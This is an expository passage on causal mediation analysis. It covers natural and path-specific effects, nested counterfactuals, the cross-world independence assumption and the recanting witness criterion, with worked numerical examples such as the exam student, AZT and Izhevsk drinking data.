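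If employers responded to this law by treating everyone as they now treat men, it would remove the total direct effect. An education program that gave women the same qualifications as men would instead remove the total indirect effect and leave the natural direct effect. The two reductions do not add up to the total effect, because either reform alone would remove the part of the gap that depends on both routes.

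Sometimes people can disable a causal path by how they carry out an action. In another of Pearl's examples, a firm that hides a decision from a competitor gets the natural direct effect of that decision, because the competitor doesn't react to it. A firm that bluffs the competitor into believing it has carried out a decision when it hasn't gets the natural indirect effect. Neither firm has to dictate the competitor's behavior.

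The use of a natural effect is less clear when nobody can stop the treatment from altering the mediator. Naimi et al. (2014) argue that its relevance depends on whether the target is the mathematical object itself or the change in the world that it represents, and that controlled direct effects may serve public-health questions better. A health agency can often supply or ban a substance but may be unable to stop a treatment from altering its level. However, controlled effects are defined by setting the mediator to the same level for everyone, which few real policies do. A campaign against aspirin would leave some patients taking it, and the treatment's benefit would then depend on which patients they were.

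## How is an effect along any chosen set of paths defined?

Natural effects divide a cause's influence into the part that passes through M and the part that doesn't. That is often too coarse, because mediators affect one another. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, take the JOBS II trial as their example. It invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave another 552 a booklet. The workshops (A) may raise people's confidence in their own abilities (L), which may help them find work (M), and both confidence and work may improve their mental health (Y). With every forward arrow drawn, four directed paths lead from A to Y:

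- A → Y
- A → L → Y
- A → M → Y
- A → L → M → Y

Holding variables constant cannot isolate the last of these, because L and M both have to change, but the change in L must reach Y only through M.

### Pearl's modified model

Pearl blocks arrows instead of fixing variables. Let ρ be the chosen set of paths. The construction has four steps:

1. Call an arrow live if it lies on a path in ρ, and blocked otherwise.
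2. For each unit, run the original model with A = a* and record the value of every variable.
3. Rewrite each function so that blocked arrows always supply the recorded values, while live arrows supply the parents' current values. Leave the noise terms alone.
4. Set A to a in the rewritten model and compute Y.

Each variable in the rewritten model therefore follows

$$V_i=f_i\big(\text{live parents},\ \text{blocked parents' values under }a^*,\ U_i\big).$$

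Write Y^ρ(a) for the result of step 4. The path-specific effect is

$$PSE_\rho=E[Y^\rho(a)]-E[Y(a^*)].$$

This is the total effect of A in the rewritten model, since setting A to a* there reproduces the recorded values.

To see the construction in numbers, add confidence (L) to the exam program and consider one student, whose noise terms are fixed. We measure her confidence, her hours of homework (M) and her exam marks (Y) from their levels without the program, and code a as 1 and a* as 0. Suppose that

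$$L=2A,\qquad M=A+L,\qquad Y=A+L+M+AM.$$

Without the program, L, M and Y are all 0. With it, L = 2, M = 1 + 2 = 3 and Y = 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9, so the total effect is 9 marks.

Now let ρ contain only A → L → M → Y, so the live arrows are A → L, L → M and M → Y. The program raises L to 2 as before, but the equation for M uses A = 0, so M = 0 + 2 = 2. The equation for Y uses A = 0 and L = 0, so Y = 0 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. The effect along this path is 2 marks. The calculation uses two values for confidence, 2 where it affects homework and 0 where it directly affects the exam.

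The natural direct and indirect effects are special cases. The natural direct effect with respect to M is the effect along A → Y and A → L → Y together, and Pearl's natural indirect effect is the effect along the two paths through M.

### One index for each path

Substituting the rewritten functions into one another removes the modified model and leaves a nested counterfactual in the original one. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, prove that this works for every path-specific effect when the variables take finitely many values. For the four-path graph, the result always has the form

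$$Y\big(a_1,\ L(a_2),\ M(a_3,\,L(a_4))\big),$$

where each index is either a or a*.

| Index | Where it enters | Path |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | directly into the equation for Y | A → Y |
| a₂ | the value of L that Y receives | A → L → Y |
| a₃ | directly into the equation for M | A → M → Y |
| a₄ | the value of L that M receives | A → L → M → Y |

The effect through re-employment but not through confidence sets only a₃ to a:

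$$E\big[Y(a^*,L(a^*),M(a,L(a^*)))\big]-E[Y(a^*)].$$

Steen and Vansteelandt note that other researchers call this the partial or semi-natural indirect effect.

For the student, the four indices give

$$Y=a_1+2a_2+a_3+2a_4+a_1a_3+2a_1a_4.$$

Setting a₄ to 1 and the rest to 0 gives 2 again.

### Edge interventions and path interventions

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) describes nested counterfactuals as responses to two kinds of intervention. An edge intervention gives A a separate value for each arrow that leaves it. In the four-path graph, three arrows leave A, so there are eight possible settings. Both copies of L receive A's value through the single arrow A → L, so a₂ and a₄ are always equal.

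Their example of such an intervention is a nicotine-free cigarette. If smoking affects cardiovascular disease only through nicotine, smoking these cigarettes has the same effect on that disease as not smoking, while the smoke still affects everything else. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen advise using edge interventions only when one can at least imagine assigning the component of the treatment that acts along a single arrow.

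A path intervention gives A a separate value for each path, so one arrow may carry two values. The arrow A → L can carry a along the path A → L → M → Y and a* along the path A → L → Y, as it did for the student. All 16 settings of the four indices are therefore possible. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also prove that a response that no edge intervention can reproduce is not identified from observational data, even if all noise terms are independent.

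We evaluate a path intervention by working backwards from Y. To find the value of M that Y receives, we keep only the assignments to paths that end in M → Y and remove that last arrow from each. This leaves assignments to A → M and A → L → M, which we use to determine M in the same way. The assigned paths must be "proper", meaning that none is the beginning of another. For example, assigning a* to A → L and a to A → L → M → Y would give two conflicting values of A for computing the L that M receives.

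In larger graphs, path interventions can also express sets of paths that Pearl's list of live arrows cannot. Suppose an upper and a lower route lead from A to L, and another upper and lower route lead from L to Y. We want the effect along only the path that takes both upper routes and the path that takes both lower routes. Together these paths use every arrow, so Pearl's construction would also include the two paths that switch between upper and lower routes at L, which a path intervention can exclude.

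### Moving and dropping blocked arrows

Different lists of blocked arrows can define the same effect. Avin and colleagues give two rules for changing the list:

- If every arrow out of a variable is blocked, unblock them all and block every arrow into that variable instead.
- If every directed path from A to Y through a blocked arrow already contains another blocked arrow further upstream, unblock the later arrow.

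Under the "moving" rule, the variable's children receive its value under a* both before and after the change. The "dropping" rule works because the later arrow would supply its reference value anyway.

Their example concerns the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients with pneumonia may take antibiotics, and those with headaches may take painkillers. All these variables except headaches affect survival directly. To find how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it, we block the arrow from painkillers to survival. Painkillers affect nothing else, so the moving rule shifts the block to the arrow from headaches to painkillers. Headaches affect only painkillers, so a second move shifts it to the arrow from AZT to headaches. The effect is therefore the same as that of an edge intervention that sets AZT to "not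 taken" on its arrow to headaches and to "taken" on all its other arrows.

Antibiotics look like a similar case, but here the block can move back only one arrow. Blocking the arrow from antibiotics to survival is equivalent to blocking the arrow from pneumonia to antibiotics. The block can't move further back towards AZT, because pneumonia also affects survival directly, along an arrow that must stay live. Pneumonia would have to depend on AZT along the direct path to survival but not along the path through antibiotics, which no edge intervention can arrange.

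### Twenty-four ways to add up the paths

With one mediator, the direct effect has a pure and a total version, depending on how the indirect path is set. With two mediators there are four paths, and each path's effect has eight versions, one for each way of setting the other three paths. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015) define all 32 versions in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* and ask which combinations add up to the total effect. Choosing one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 sums, of which only 24 are guaranteed to equal the total effect.

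These 24 correspond to the orders in which the four indices can switch from a* to a. Let F(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) be the mean of the nested counterfactual. If the paths switch in the order of their indices, then

$$\begin{aligned}
TE={}&[F(1,0,0,0)-F(0,0,0,0)]+[F(1,1,0,0)-F(1,0,0,0)]\\
&+[F(1,1,1,0)-F(1,1,0,0)]+[F(1,1,1,1)-F(1,1,1,0)].
\end{aligned}$$

Neighboring terms cancel in every order. For the student, F is her own outcome, and this order gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9. The 24 orders split her 9 marks in four different ways.

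| When A → Y switches | Orders | A → Y | A → L → Y | A → M → Y | A → L → M → Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both paths through M | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After A → M → Y, before A → L → M → Y | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| After A → L → M → Y, before A → M → Y | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After both | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The direct path accounts for anything from 1 to 4 marks, with the same student and the same functions.

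Measuring each path's effect with the other three paths at a* avoids choosing an order, but the effects no longer add up to the total effect. Here they sum to 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6. Daniel and colleagues point out that Albert and Nelson (2011) divided each path's effect by such a sum, so their proportions are not shares of the total effect. For the student, the direct path's effect is 1/6 of the sum but 1/9 of the total effect.

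The number of orders grows very fast. Three ordered mediators create eight paths and therefore 8! = 40,320 additive splits.

### When the versions agree

For every path, all eight versions of its effect agree if and only if F is a sum of four separate terms, one for each index. The student's formula is not such a sum because it contains the products a₁a₃ and 2a₁a₄, which come from the term AM in the equation for her marks. The index a₂ appears in no product, so the effect along A → L → Y is 2 in every split. Without the term AM, the equations would be linear and all 24 splits would be the same.

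Paths can interact even when no equation multiplies two variables. Let M = A + L and L = 2A as before, but let Y = M². Then Y = (a₃ + 2a₄)², and A → M → Y adds 1 mark if it switches first but 9 − 4 = 5 marks if it switches after A → L → M → Y.

Whether a route's effect is the same in either switching order also depends on the scale. Suppose either of two routes alone raises a risk from 10% to 20%, and both together raise it to 40%. A route then adds 10 percentage points when it switches first and 20 when it switches second, but it doubles the risk in both cases. Steen and Vansteelandt note that natural effects expressed as risk ratios multiply to give the total risk ratio, just as risk differences add up to the total difference.

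The average values of the mediators may not be enough to calculate a path's average effect in a population. Daniel and colleagues work out all 32 effects for linear equations with interactions. If L affects M, and the treatment's direct effect depends on the product LM, the average direct effect includes a term with the variance of L, because people with high L also tend to have high M, which raises the average of the product. Some other effects also depend on the covariance between L(a) and L(a*), two values that nobody observes in the same person.

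### Heavy drinking and blood pressure in Izhevsk

Daniel and colleagues applied these definitions to 1,275 men from the Izhevsk Family Study in Russia. The treatment was heavy drinking, defined as more than 10 liters of ethanol in the previous year, and the outcome was systolic blood pressure. The mediators were body mass index (L) and the liver enzyme gamma-glutamyl transpeptidase, or GGT (M). The researchers assumed that body mass index affects GGT but not the reverse.

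They fitted a regression for each mediator and one for blood pressure, adjusting for age, socioeconomic status and smoking. The models included all interactions between drinking and the mediators, so that the data determined how much the eight versions differed. They then simulated blood pressure under all 16 settings of the indices.

Heavy drinking raised blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg (95% confidence interval 3.89 to 11.37). The table is based on an assumed perfect correlation between a man's body mass index with and without heavy drinking, given his measured characteristics. The averages are over the 24 splits.

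| Path | Range of the eight versions (mmHg) | Average | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mediator | 5.07 to 5.25 | 5.15 | 1.57 to 8.73 |
| Body mass index only | −0.43 to −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.98 to 0.18 |
| GGT only | 2.85 to 3.10 | 2.96 | 1.56 to 4.36 |
| Body mass index, then GGT | −0.12 to −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.22 to 0.05 |

The choice of order changed no path's effect by more than 0.25 mmHg, far less than the sampling uncertainty. Daniel and colleagues conclude that one split would have been enough to compare the paths in this example. They found only weak evidence of interactions, although a sample of this size could easily miss modest ones. When they assumed no correlation between a man's two body mass indices, the range for the path through body mass index alone widened to between −0.54 and −0.18, but these effects are still small.

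Dropping the interactions from the model made more difference than changing the order. In a linear model without them, the estimated effect through GGT alone was 2.34 mmHg instead of 2.96. Daniel and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar, and they may well be right, since the intervals are wide.

Poor measurement of drinking is a bigger worry. GGT may be a good proxy for how much a man really drinks. If so, and if his drinking is recorded inaccurately, his GGT level would carry information that the record misses, and the analysis would attribute to GGT effects that belong to other paths. Daniel and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the estimate for GGT. The estimates also rely on the assumption that age, socioeconomic status and smoking account for all confounding of the effects of drinking.

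### Averaging, merging and reporting interactions

When the versions disagree, a researcher can use the decision at hand to help choose among them. If a* is the standard treatment and a is a new one, Daniel and colleagues find it most natural to measure the effect along each path with the other paths set to a*. If the researcher requires this for only one path of special interest, 6 of the 24 splits remain.

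Another option is to average over all 24 orders. Each path's effect gives a weight of 1/4 to the version with all other paths at a*, 1/4 to the version with all of them at a, and 1/12 to each of the six in between. Game theorists use the same rule, the Shapley value, to divide a joint gain among players. The student's average effects are 2.5 marks for A → Y, 2 for A → L → Y, 1.5 for A → M → Y and 3 for A → L → M → Y. With one mediator, these averages match the result of a particular randomized experiment, but Daniel and colleagues know of no similar interpretation for two or more. They suggest reporting the averages together with how much the versions vary. This seems important because no actual change to the program would give the student 2.5 marks along the direct path.

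Merging paths reduces the number of versions by forcing some indices to be equal. If a₂ = a₄, the two paths that start with A → L form one effect, "everything through L", and the other two effects are A → M → Y and A → Y. Each effect then has four versions, and there are six additive splits. Each nested counterfactual is then also an edge intervention, because L has only one value. Merging the two paths through M (a₃ = a₄) gives "everything through M" instead. That may suit the JOBS II question about re-employment better, but L can then still need two values.

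One can also report an interaction separately instead of assigning it to a path. With a single mediator, Steen and Vansteelandt describe a three-way split, due to VanderWeele, into a pure direct effect, a pure indirect effect and a "mediated interaction", which is the 0.105 left over in the enzyme example. For the student's four paths, the pure effects are 1, 2, 1 and 2. Of the remaining 3 marks, 1 needs both A → Y and A → M → Y, and 2 need both A → Y and A → L → M → Y. This split doesn't depend on an order, but it does depend on which treatment value is the reference. In general, four paths can have 11 interaction terms besides their four pure effects, so the student's report, with only two, is unusually short.

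### What a path's effect means

The table gives four answers to how many of the student's 9 marks come from the direct path. Weinberger accepts that nobody can fully separate the contributions of interacting paths, and considers it misleading to describe path-specific effects as parts of a total. On his account, a path's effect is what a particular change in the treatment would do if only that path transmitted it. If the student starts without the program, introducing it along only the direct path would raise her score by 1 mark. If she starts with the program, withdrawing it along only that path would lower her score by 4.

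Weinberger calls the pure version of an effect "sufficient" and the total version "necessary". The pill's sufficient direct effect is relevant to a woman who doesn't take it, and its necessary direct effect is relevant to a woman who does. In each case the reference value acts as a default. Weinberger leaves open whether the choice of default is only practical or reflects something deeper about causation.

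Eells would still object that women in whom the pill has no effect on pregnancy are a different population, and that we can't learn anything from effects in that population about women in whom both paths operate. Weinberger replies that the same structural equations govern both groups, and that the intervention changes only the values put into them. Hitchcock avoids the dispute by treating a cause's net effect and its component effect along a path as separate concepts. According to Weinberger, Hitchcock's component effect resembles a controlled direct effect, but Hitchcock doesn't say which value of the mediator to use or how component effects relate to the net effect.

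Weinberger's reply seems sound for the pill, where a woman's pregnancy status takes one value at a time. It is harder to accept for the student, whose confidence has to be 2 for her homework and 0 for her exam. We can calculate an answer from the equations, but they don't show how a teacher could give her both levels of confidence at once.

Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, want a definition that specifies the manipulation explicitly. They treat arrows as channels for information, and their "path intervention" sends the information A = a along the chosen path only. Arrows off the path carry the values that actually occurred, and the variables on the path get newly drawn noise terms. The definition extends to graphs with feedback loops, and its effects can be identified in cases where effects based on nested counterfactuals cannot.

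However, the new noise can change outcomes even when the program has no effect. Suppose the program does nothing, a coin flip determines each student's confidence, homework copies confidence, and a student passes if homework and confidence match. Everyone passes. An intervention of this kind along A → L → M → Y redraws the confidence that determines homework but keeps the original confidence for the exam, so only half the students pass. Comparing such an intervention for a with one for a* correctly gives zero, but neither side of the comparison describes what happens to an actual student. The nested counterfactual keeps each student's own coin flip, so everyone still passes.

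## What must be assumed to compute a natural effect from data?

We computed E[Y(a, M(a*))] = 0.56 in the enzyme example by combining the recovery rates of treated patients with the enzyme levels of untreated ones. This was valid because the example assumed independent noise terms. Some extra assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Robins and Greenland showed in 1992 that randomizing an exposure does not by itself separate direct from indirect effects. This holds even in a crossover trial, where every participant spends one period exposed and another unexposed.

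The drug raises the share of patients with the enzyme from 40% to 75%, so at least 35% of patients have the enzyme only when they take the drug. A crossover trial shows whether such a patient recovers with both the drug and the enzyme, and whether she recovers with neither. But her natural direct effect depends on whether she would recover with the drug and without the enzyme, a combination that occurs in neither period of the trial.

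If the drug and the enzyme never interacted in any patient, the drug's direct effect on each patient would be the same at every enzyme level. A trial that randomized both the drug and a way of blocking the enzyme could then measure that effect. But Robins and Greenland show that if the drug and the enzyme do interact, even this trial cannot separate the direct and indirect effects.

Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, describe an experiment that would be enough to compute a natural effect. The experimenter withholds the drug, records each patient's enzyme level and returns her to her original state. The experimenter then gives her the drug while holding her enzyme at the recorded level. Returning people to their original state is rarely possible, and it is impossible if the outcome is death.

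### Deriving the mediation formula

Without such an experiment, we need assumptions to express the nested counterfactual in terms of quantities we can estimate from data. Suppose for now that there are no covariates.

$$\begin{aligned}
E[Y(a,M(a^*))]&=\sum_m E[Y(a,M(a^*))\mid M(a^*)=m]\,P(M(a^*)=m)&&(1)\\
&=\sum_m E[Y(a,m)\mid M(a^*)=m]\,P(M(a^*)=m)&&(2)\\
&=\sum_m E[Y(a,m)]\,P(M(a^*)=m)&&(3)\\
&=\sum_m E[Y\mid A=a,M=m]\,P(M=m\mid A=a^*)&&(4)
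\end{aligned}$$

Line 1 groups people by the mediator value they would have under a* and averages over the groups. This step follows from ordinary probability and requires no causal assumptions. Line 2 replaces M(a*) with m within the group where the two are equal.

Line 3 uses cross-world independence, the assumption that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a*) for every m. In the example, line 2 uses the recovery rate with the drug and without the enzyme among patients who would lack the enzyme if untreated. Line 3 replaces it with the rate we would see if we gave all patients the drug and removed their enzyme. The two rates can differ, for instance if patients who naturally lack the enzyme respond unusually well to the drug.

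Two separate experiments could supply everything in line 3. One would set both A and M to obtain E[Y(a, m)], and the other would set A to a* and record M. Steen and Vansteelandt describe cross-world independence as the further assumption that lets us combine the results of the two experiments.

Line 4, called the mediation formula, replaces these experimental results with frequencies from records. We used it to get 0.56 for the drug.

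If a set of baseline covariates C affects both M and Y, cross-world independence only has to hold among people with the same C. The formula is then applied within each group and averaged over the groups:

$$E[Y(a,M(a^*))]=\sum_{c}\sum_{m}E[Y\mid a,m,c]\,P(m\mid a^*,c)\,P(c).$$

### The other conditions

Besides cross-world independence, the derivation needs the following:

- **Consistency.** The earlier requirement on Y(a) now extends to M(a) and Y(a, m). Line 2 also requires that Y(a, M(a*)) equals Y(a, m) whenever M(a*) = m. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) treats this as a different kind of consistency because it connects potential values with one another and not with observed data. It could fail if an injected enzyme worked differently from one that the body had made.
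- **Positivity.** In every covariate group, every relevant mediator value must occur under each treatment. If all treated patients had the enzyme, no record would show how the drug works without it.
- **No unmeasured confounding** of A with M or Y given C, or of M with Y given A and C. Baron and Kenny's linear model needed the same, and randomizing both A and M would guarantee it.

These conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. For example, if the treatment and the mediator do not interact in any individual, the natural direct effect equals any controlled direct effect, and we can compute it without cross-world independence.

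We also have to know that the treatment comes before the mediator. Ghassami (2026), in *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity*, considers the effect of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, on uric acid. Poorly working kidneys remove less PFAS from the blood, but PFAS may also harm the kidneys, so kidney function could be a confounder or a mediator.

The direct effect depends on whether the drug or the enzyme came first. Suppose half the patients in the enzyme example took the drug, so that 57.5% of all patients had the enzyme. If the enzyme was there first and influenced who got the drug, the drug's whole effect is direct and equals 0.425 × 0.20 + 0.575 × 0.50, or about 0.37. If the drug came first, the natural direct effect is 0.32. Ghassami proves that no single calculation from the records is correct in both cases.

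### Two readings of the same graph

Whether cross-world independence holds depends on how we interpret the graph A → M → Y with its direct arrow A → Y. Pearl interprets it as a structural causal model with independent noise terms. The same noise term, U_M, determines both M(a) and M(a*), while U_Y determines Y(a, m) for every a and m. Since U_M and U_Y are independent, M(a*) is independent of Y(a, m), and the mediation formula follows from the graph.

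Robins's 1986 reading assumes less than Pearl's. For any one choice of a and m, it assumes that A, M(a) and Y(a, m) are independent of one another. It assumes nothing about how M(a*) is related to Y(a, m), because nobody can be under both a* and a. Pearl's version is called the nonparametric structural equation model with independent errors (NPSEM-IE), and Robins's is called the finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph (FFRCISTG). We can call them the independent-noise model and the single-world model.

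Every independent-noise model is also a single-world model, but the reverse is not true. Both give the same results for every experiment on A, M or both, so they also give the same total and controlled effects. Only the independent-noise model identifies natural effects.

The independent-noise model assumes much more than the single-world model. If A, M and Y each have two values, there are seven variables to describe: A, M under each treatment, and Y under each of the four combinations of treatment and mediator. Their joint distribution has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 free probabilities. The single-world model removes 14 of these, while the independent-noise model removes 108. The remaining 19 are 1 for A, 3 for the pair of M values and 15 for the four Y values. All the experiments and records together determine only seven numbers.

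Wang and colleagues connect the two readings to different views of causality. The potential-outcomes tradition compares what would happen under different treatments and doesn't require a full account of how outcomes arise. Independent-noise models come from a mechanistic tradition in which functions determine everything and randomness reflects our ignorance of their inputs. If we believe such functions exist, it is natural to ask for a person's outcome under a mixture of treatments.

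### When every experiment is right and the natural effect is wrong

In an appendix, Robins and Richardson describe a process that fits the single-world model but not the independent-noise model. The treatment is smoking, the mediator is high blood pressure and the outcome is a heart attack. The body makes a substance, U, that lowers blood pressure by binding to receptors in the neck. Nicotine permanently occupies these receptors, so U has no effect on smokers' blood pressure. U can also damage the arteries of the heart, but only when a protein is present that appears in response to other chemicals in smoke.

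U therefore affects blood pressure only in nonsmokers and heart attacks only in smokers, so it does not confound blood pressure with heart attacks in either group. But it connects a person's blood pressure without smoking, M(a*), to her risk of a heart attack with smoking, Y(a, m).

In a simplified version with invented numbers, half the population makes U, and only smokers have heart attacks. Among smokers, 75% have high blood pressure, whether or not they make U.

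| | Blood pressure without smoking | Heart attack if smoking with normal pressure | Heart attack if smoking with high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes U | normal | no | yes |
| Does not make U | high | no | no |

In the records, half the smokers with high blood pressure have heart attacks, and no smokers with normal blood pressure do. Half the nonsmokers have high blood pressure. The mediation formula gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the natural direct effect appears to be 25 percentage points.

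The true direct effect is zero. If people smoked but kept the blood pressure they would have had without smoking, those who make U would have normal pressure and would not have a heart attack. The others would have high pressure, but they cannot have a heart attack in any case. Smoking causes heart attacks in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of people, and the formula wrongly attributes two thirds of this to the direct effect.

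Every experimental prediction made from the records is nevertheless correct. If everyone is made to smoke, 37.5% of people have heart attacks. If everyone is made to smoke and given high blood pressure, 50% do, and if everyone is made to smoke and given normal blood pressure, none do.

No experiment on these three variables could expose the error, as a second hypothetical population shows. In this population, a different substance, V, determines nonsmokers' blood pressure, and half the people make V, independently of whether they make U. The records and the results of every experiment are the same as before. But a quarter of the population makes U without making V, and these people would have a heart attack if they smoked with their nonsmoking blood pressure. The natural direct effect is 25 points, and the mediation formula is correct. The two populations differ only in how M(a*) and Y(a,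 m) are related within a person, and an experiment that assigns each person one treatment cannot measure both in the same person.

A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could distinguish them, but it would add a variable that the graph doesn't contain. Robins and Richardson develop this idea with an expanded graph, and *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) uses it to make claims about mediation testable in future trials.

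### Could this happen in a real study?

Robins and Richardson leave readers to judge how realistic their example is. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives another, about whether knee replacement improves quality of life by increasing walking speed. Suppose a gene damages the knee joint and slows people down, but doesn't do this once the knee is artificial. The gene also impairs healing, so people who have it are more likely to be left with scars from the surgery that lower their quality of life. The gene therefore affects walking speed only if people don't have the surgery, and affects quality of life in other ways only if they do.

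Andrews and Didelez call such a gene a "cross-world confounder". No study has found a gene with exactly these properties, but they consider one plausible because there is evidence that both walking speed and scarring have a genetic component. The example also requires that scars do not slow people down. If they did, scarring, which the treatment affects, would be an ordinary confounder of walking speed and quality of life.

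Researchers often check cross-world independence only by looking for a confounder that the treatment affects. Andrews and Didelez point out that this check is enough only if the independent-noise model is true. A researcher should also ask whether anything influences both the mediator under one treatment and the outcome under the other. We can't tell from either example how often such an influence exists, but the smoking numbers show that the resulting error can be as large as the estimated effect.

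### Does it matter that the assumption is untestable?

Some critics, following Karl Popper, object that a theory isn't scientific if no experiment could refute its predictions. Robins and Richardson name the statistician Philip Dawid as one of these critics. In the smoking example, the independent-noise model predicts a particular natural direct effect, but no experiment on smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks could refute that prediction.

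One reply is that the graph is incomplete. Robins and Richardson link Pearl's position to the view that dependence between the counterfactuals of different variables always comes from common causes, which belong in the graph, though they add that he gave different arguments in his 2000 book. On this view, U should have arrows to both blood pressure and heart attacks, because it affects each of them under some treatment. If U is measured, the mediation formula with U as a covariate gives the correct answer of zero.

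This seems right as a defense of the independent-noise model, which was never meant for graphs that omit a common cause. Pearl also argues that we can meaningfully justify independence between counterfactuals only by translating it into claims about causal structure. It is easier to ask a physiologist what affects blood pressure than to ask whether Y(a, m) is independent of M(a*). But the reply doesn't help someone who doesn't know that U exists. An ordinary confounder of blood pressure and heart attacks would make the records differ from the results of an experiment that set blood pressure, but U would not.

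Another reply to the critics is that testability may not separate natural effects from other effects as sharply as they suppose. Robins and Richardson note that experiments on the graph's variables may be unethical or impossible. Even when researchers can run them, they usually have to assume that the participants resemble the people in the records and that the intervention changes only what it is meant to change. Robins and Richardson say that many philosophers of science therefore reject a strict division between effects that can and cannot be checked by experiment.

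Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, accept that the assumptions used to identify causal effects are generally untestable and must rest on knowledge of the subject. But they call cross-world independence "qualitatively different" because randomization cannot enforce it and data cannot falsify it. That distinction seems important because we can at least describe a trial that would remove doubt about whether M and Y are unconfounded, even if it would be too expensive to run. A trial that did the same for cross-world independence would have to return people to their original state. Stating the assumption lets readers judge it but doesn't make the estimate more likely to be correct.

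Researchers who reject the assumption can calculate the range of natural effects compatible with the data. Robins and Richardson do this, and *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) does it for additional settings.

### A marker for the missing counterfactual

Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, ask what would have to be true for a natural effect to become a question about a single world. Their answer is a baseline marker, S, that reveals what a person's mediator would be under a*. If S = M(a*), then

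$$E[Y(a,M(a^*))]=\sum_{s}E[Y(a,s)\mid S=s]\,P(S=s).$$

Each term on the right now describes people who receive treatment a and a fixed mediator value, grouped by a characteristic they had before treatment.

One example is a vaccine trial in which infection is the mediator and the outcome is an adverse event such as myocarditis, heart inflammation that can follow either vaccination or infection. The marker identifies the people whose exposure and susceptibility would lead to infection if they were unvaccinated. It equals M(a*) if people without the marker never become infected, vaccinated or not, and people with it always become infected if unvaccinated. Together these conditions imply that the vaccine never causes an infection.

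If researchers could measure the marker, a single infection in someone without it would refute the first condition, and an unvaccinated person who had the marker but stayed healthy would refute the second. They could also check cross-world independence in a trial that set both vaccination and infection, by comparing the outcomes of people with and without the marker. In the smoking example, a blood test for U would show what a smoker's blood pressure would be if she didn't smoke. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings, and a marker that predicts infection perfectly is hard to imagine outside an idealized trial.

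## Which path-specific effects cannot be identified even from experiments?

Suppose we accept the independent-noise model, measure every variable in the graph and can run any experiment on them. Natural effects are then identified in the graph with a single mediator, but some path-specific effects are not identified when mediators affect one another. Avin and colleagues found a simple graphical test for which effects are identified.

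### The recanting witness

As before, call an arrow live if it lies on a chosen path and blocked otherwise. A variable R, other than A, is a recanting witness if the graph contains three directed paths:

- a path from A to R that uses only live arrows,
- a path from R to Y that uses only live arrows, and
- a path from R to Y that includes a blocked arrow.

Avin and colleagues prove that if there is a recanting witness, no set of experiments on the graph's variables identifies the effect. They also prove that experiments do identify it when there are no recanting witnesses or hidden common causes. Each person in these experiments takes part under only one setting.

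We only need to check the variables that A affects directly. If there is a witness, the first variable after A on the live path to it also has both a live and a blocked continuation to Y. An effect therefore passes the test exactly when, for each arrow leaving A, the paths that start with that arrow are either all chosen or all left out. If p arrows leave A, there are 2ᵖ ways to do this, a count that Robins and Richardson also give.

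### Painkillers and antibiotics

In Avin and colleagues' AZT example, patients may take painkillers for the headaches that the drug causes and antibiotics for pneumonia. We can ask how many patients on AZT would survive if they took the same painkillers they would have taken without it. We can ask the same about antibiotics, but only the question about painkillers passes the test.

Take some invented numbers. AZT raises the share of patients with headaches (H) from 10% to 40%, and patients take painkillers if and only if they have headaches. With AZT, 79% of patients would survive if everyone took painkillers and 89% if nobody did. Overall survival with AZT is 0.4 × 79 + 0.6 × 89 = 85%. To answer the question about painkillers, we replace 40% with 10%:

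$$E[Y(a,H(a^*))]=\sum_h E[Y(a,h)]\,P(H(a^*)=h)=0.1\times 0.79+0.9\times 0.89=0.88.$$

One experiment gives everyone AZT and sets headaches (or, with these numbers, painkillers), and another withholds AZT and records headaches. Multiplying their results requires cross-world independence, which holds in the independent-noise model. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so blocking the arrow from painkillers to survival leaves no unblocked path from headaches to survival, and there is no recanting witness.

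If we instead block the arrow from antibiotics to survival, pneumonia is a witness, because it still affects survival directly while its path through antibiotics is blocked. Suppose AZT raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 20% to 50%, and patients take antibiotics if and only if they have pneumonia. Survival with AZT is as follows.

| | Without antibiotics | With antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
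| No pneumonia | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 40% | 80% |

If a patient takes AZT but only the antibiotics she would have taken without it, her outcome depends on both whether she would have pneumonia with AZT and whether she would have it without AZT.

| Pneumonia without AZT | Pneumonia with AZT | Survival with AZT and the antibiotics she would take without it |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 90% |
| no | yes | 40% |
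| yes | yes | 80% |
| yes | no | 90% |

Experiments show that 20% of patients get pneumonia without AZT and 50% with it, but not how many would get it either way. If the 20% are all among the 50%, then 30% of patients have pneumonia and no antibiotics, and survival is 0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 73%. If the two groups don't overlap, 50% have pneumonia and no antibiotics, and survival is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65%.

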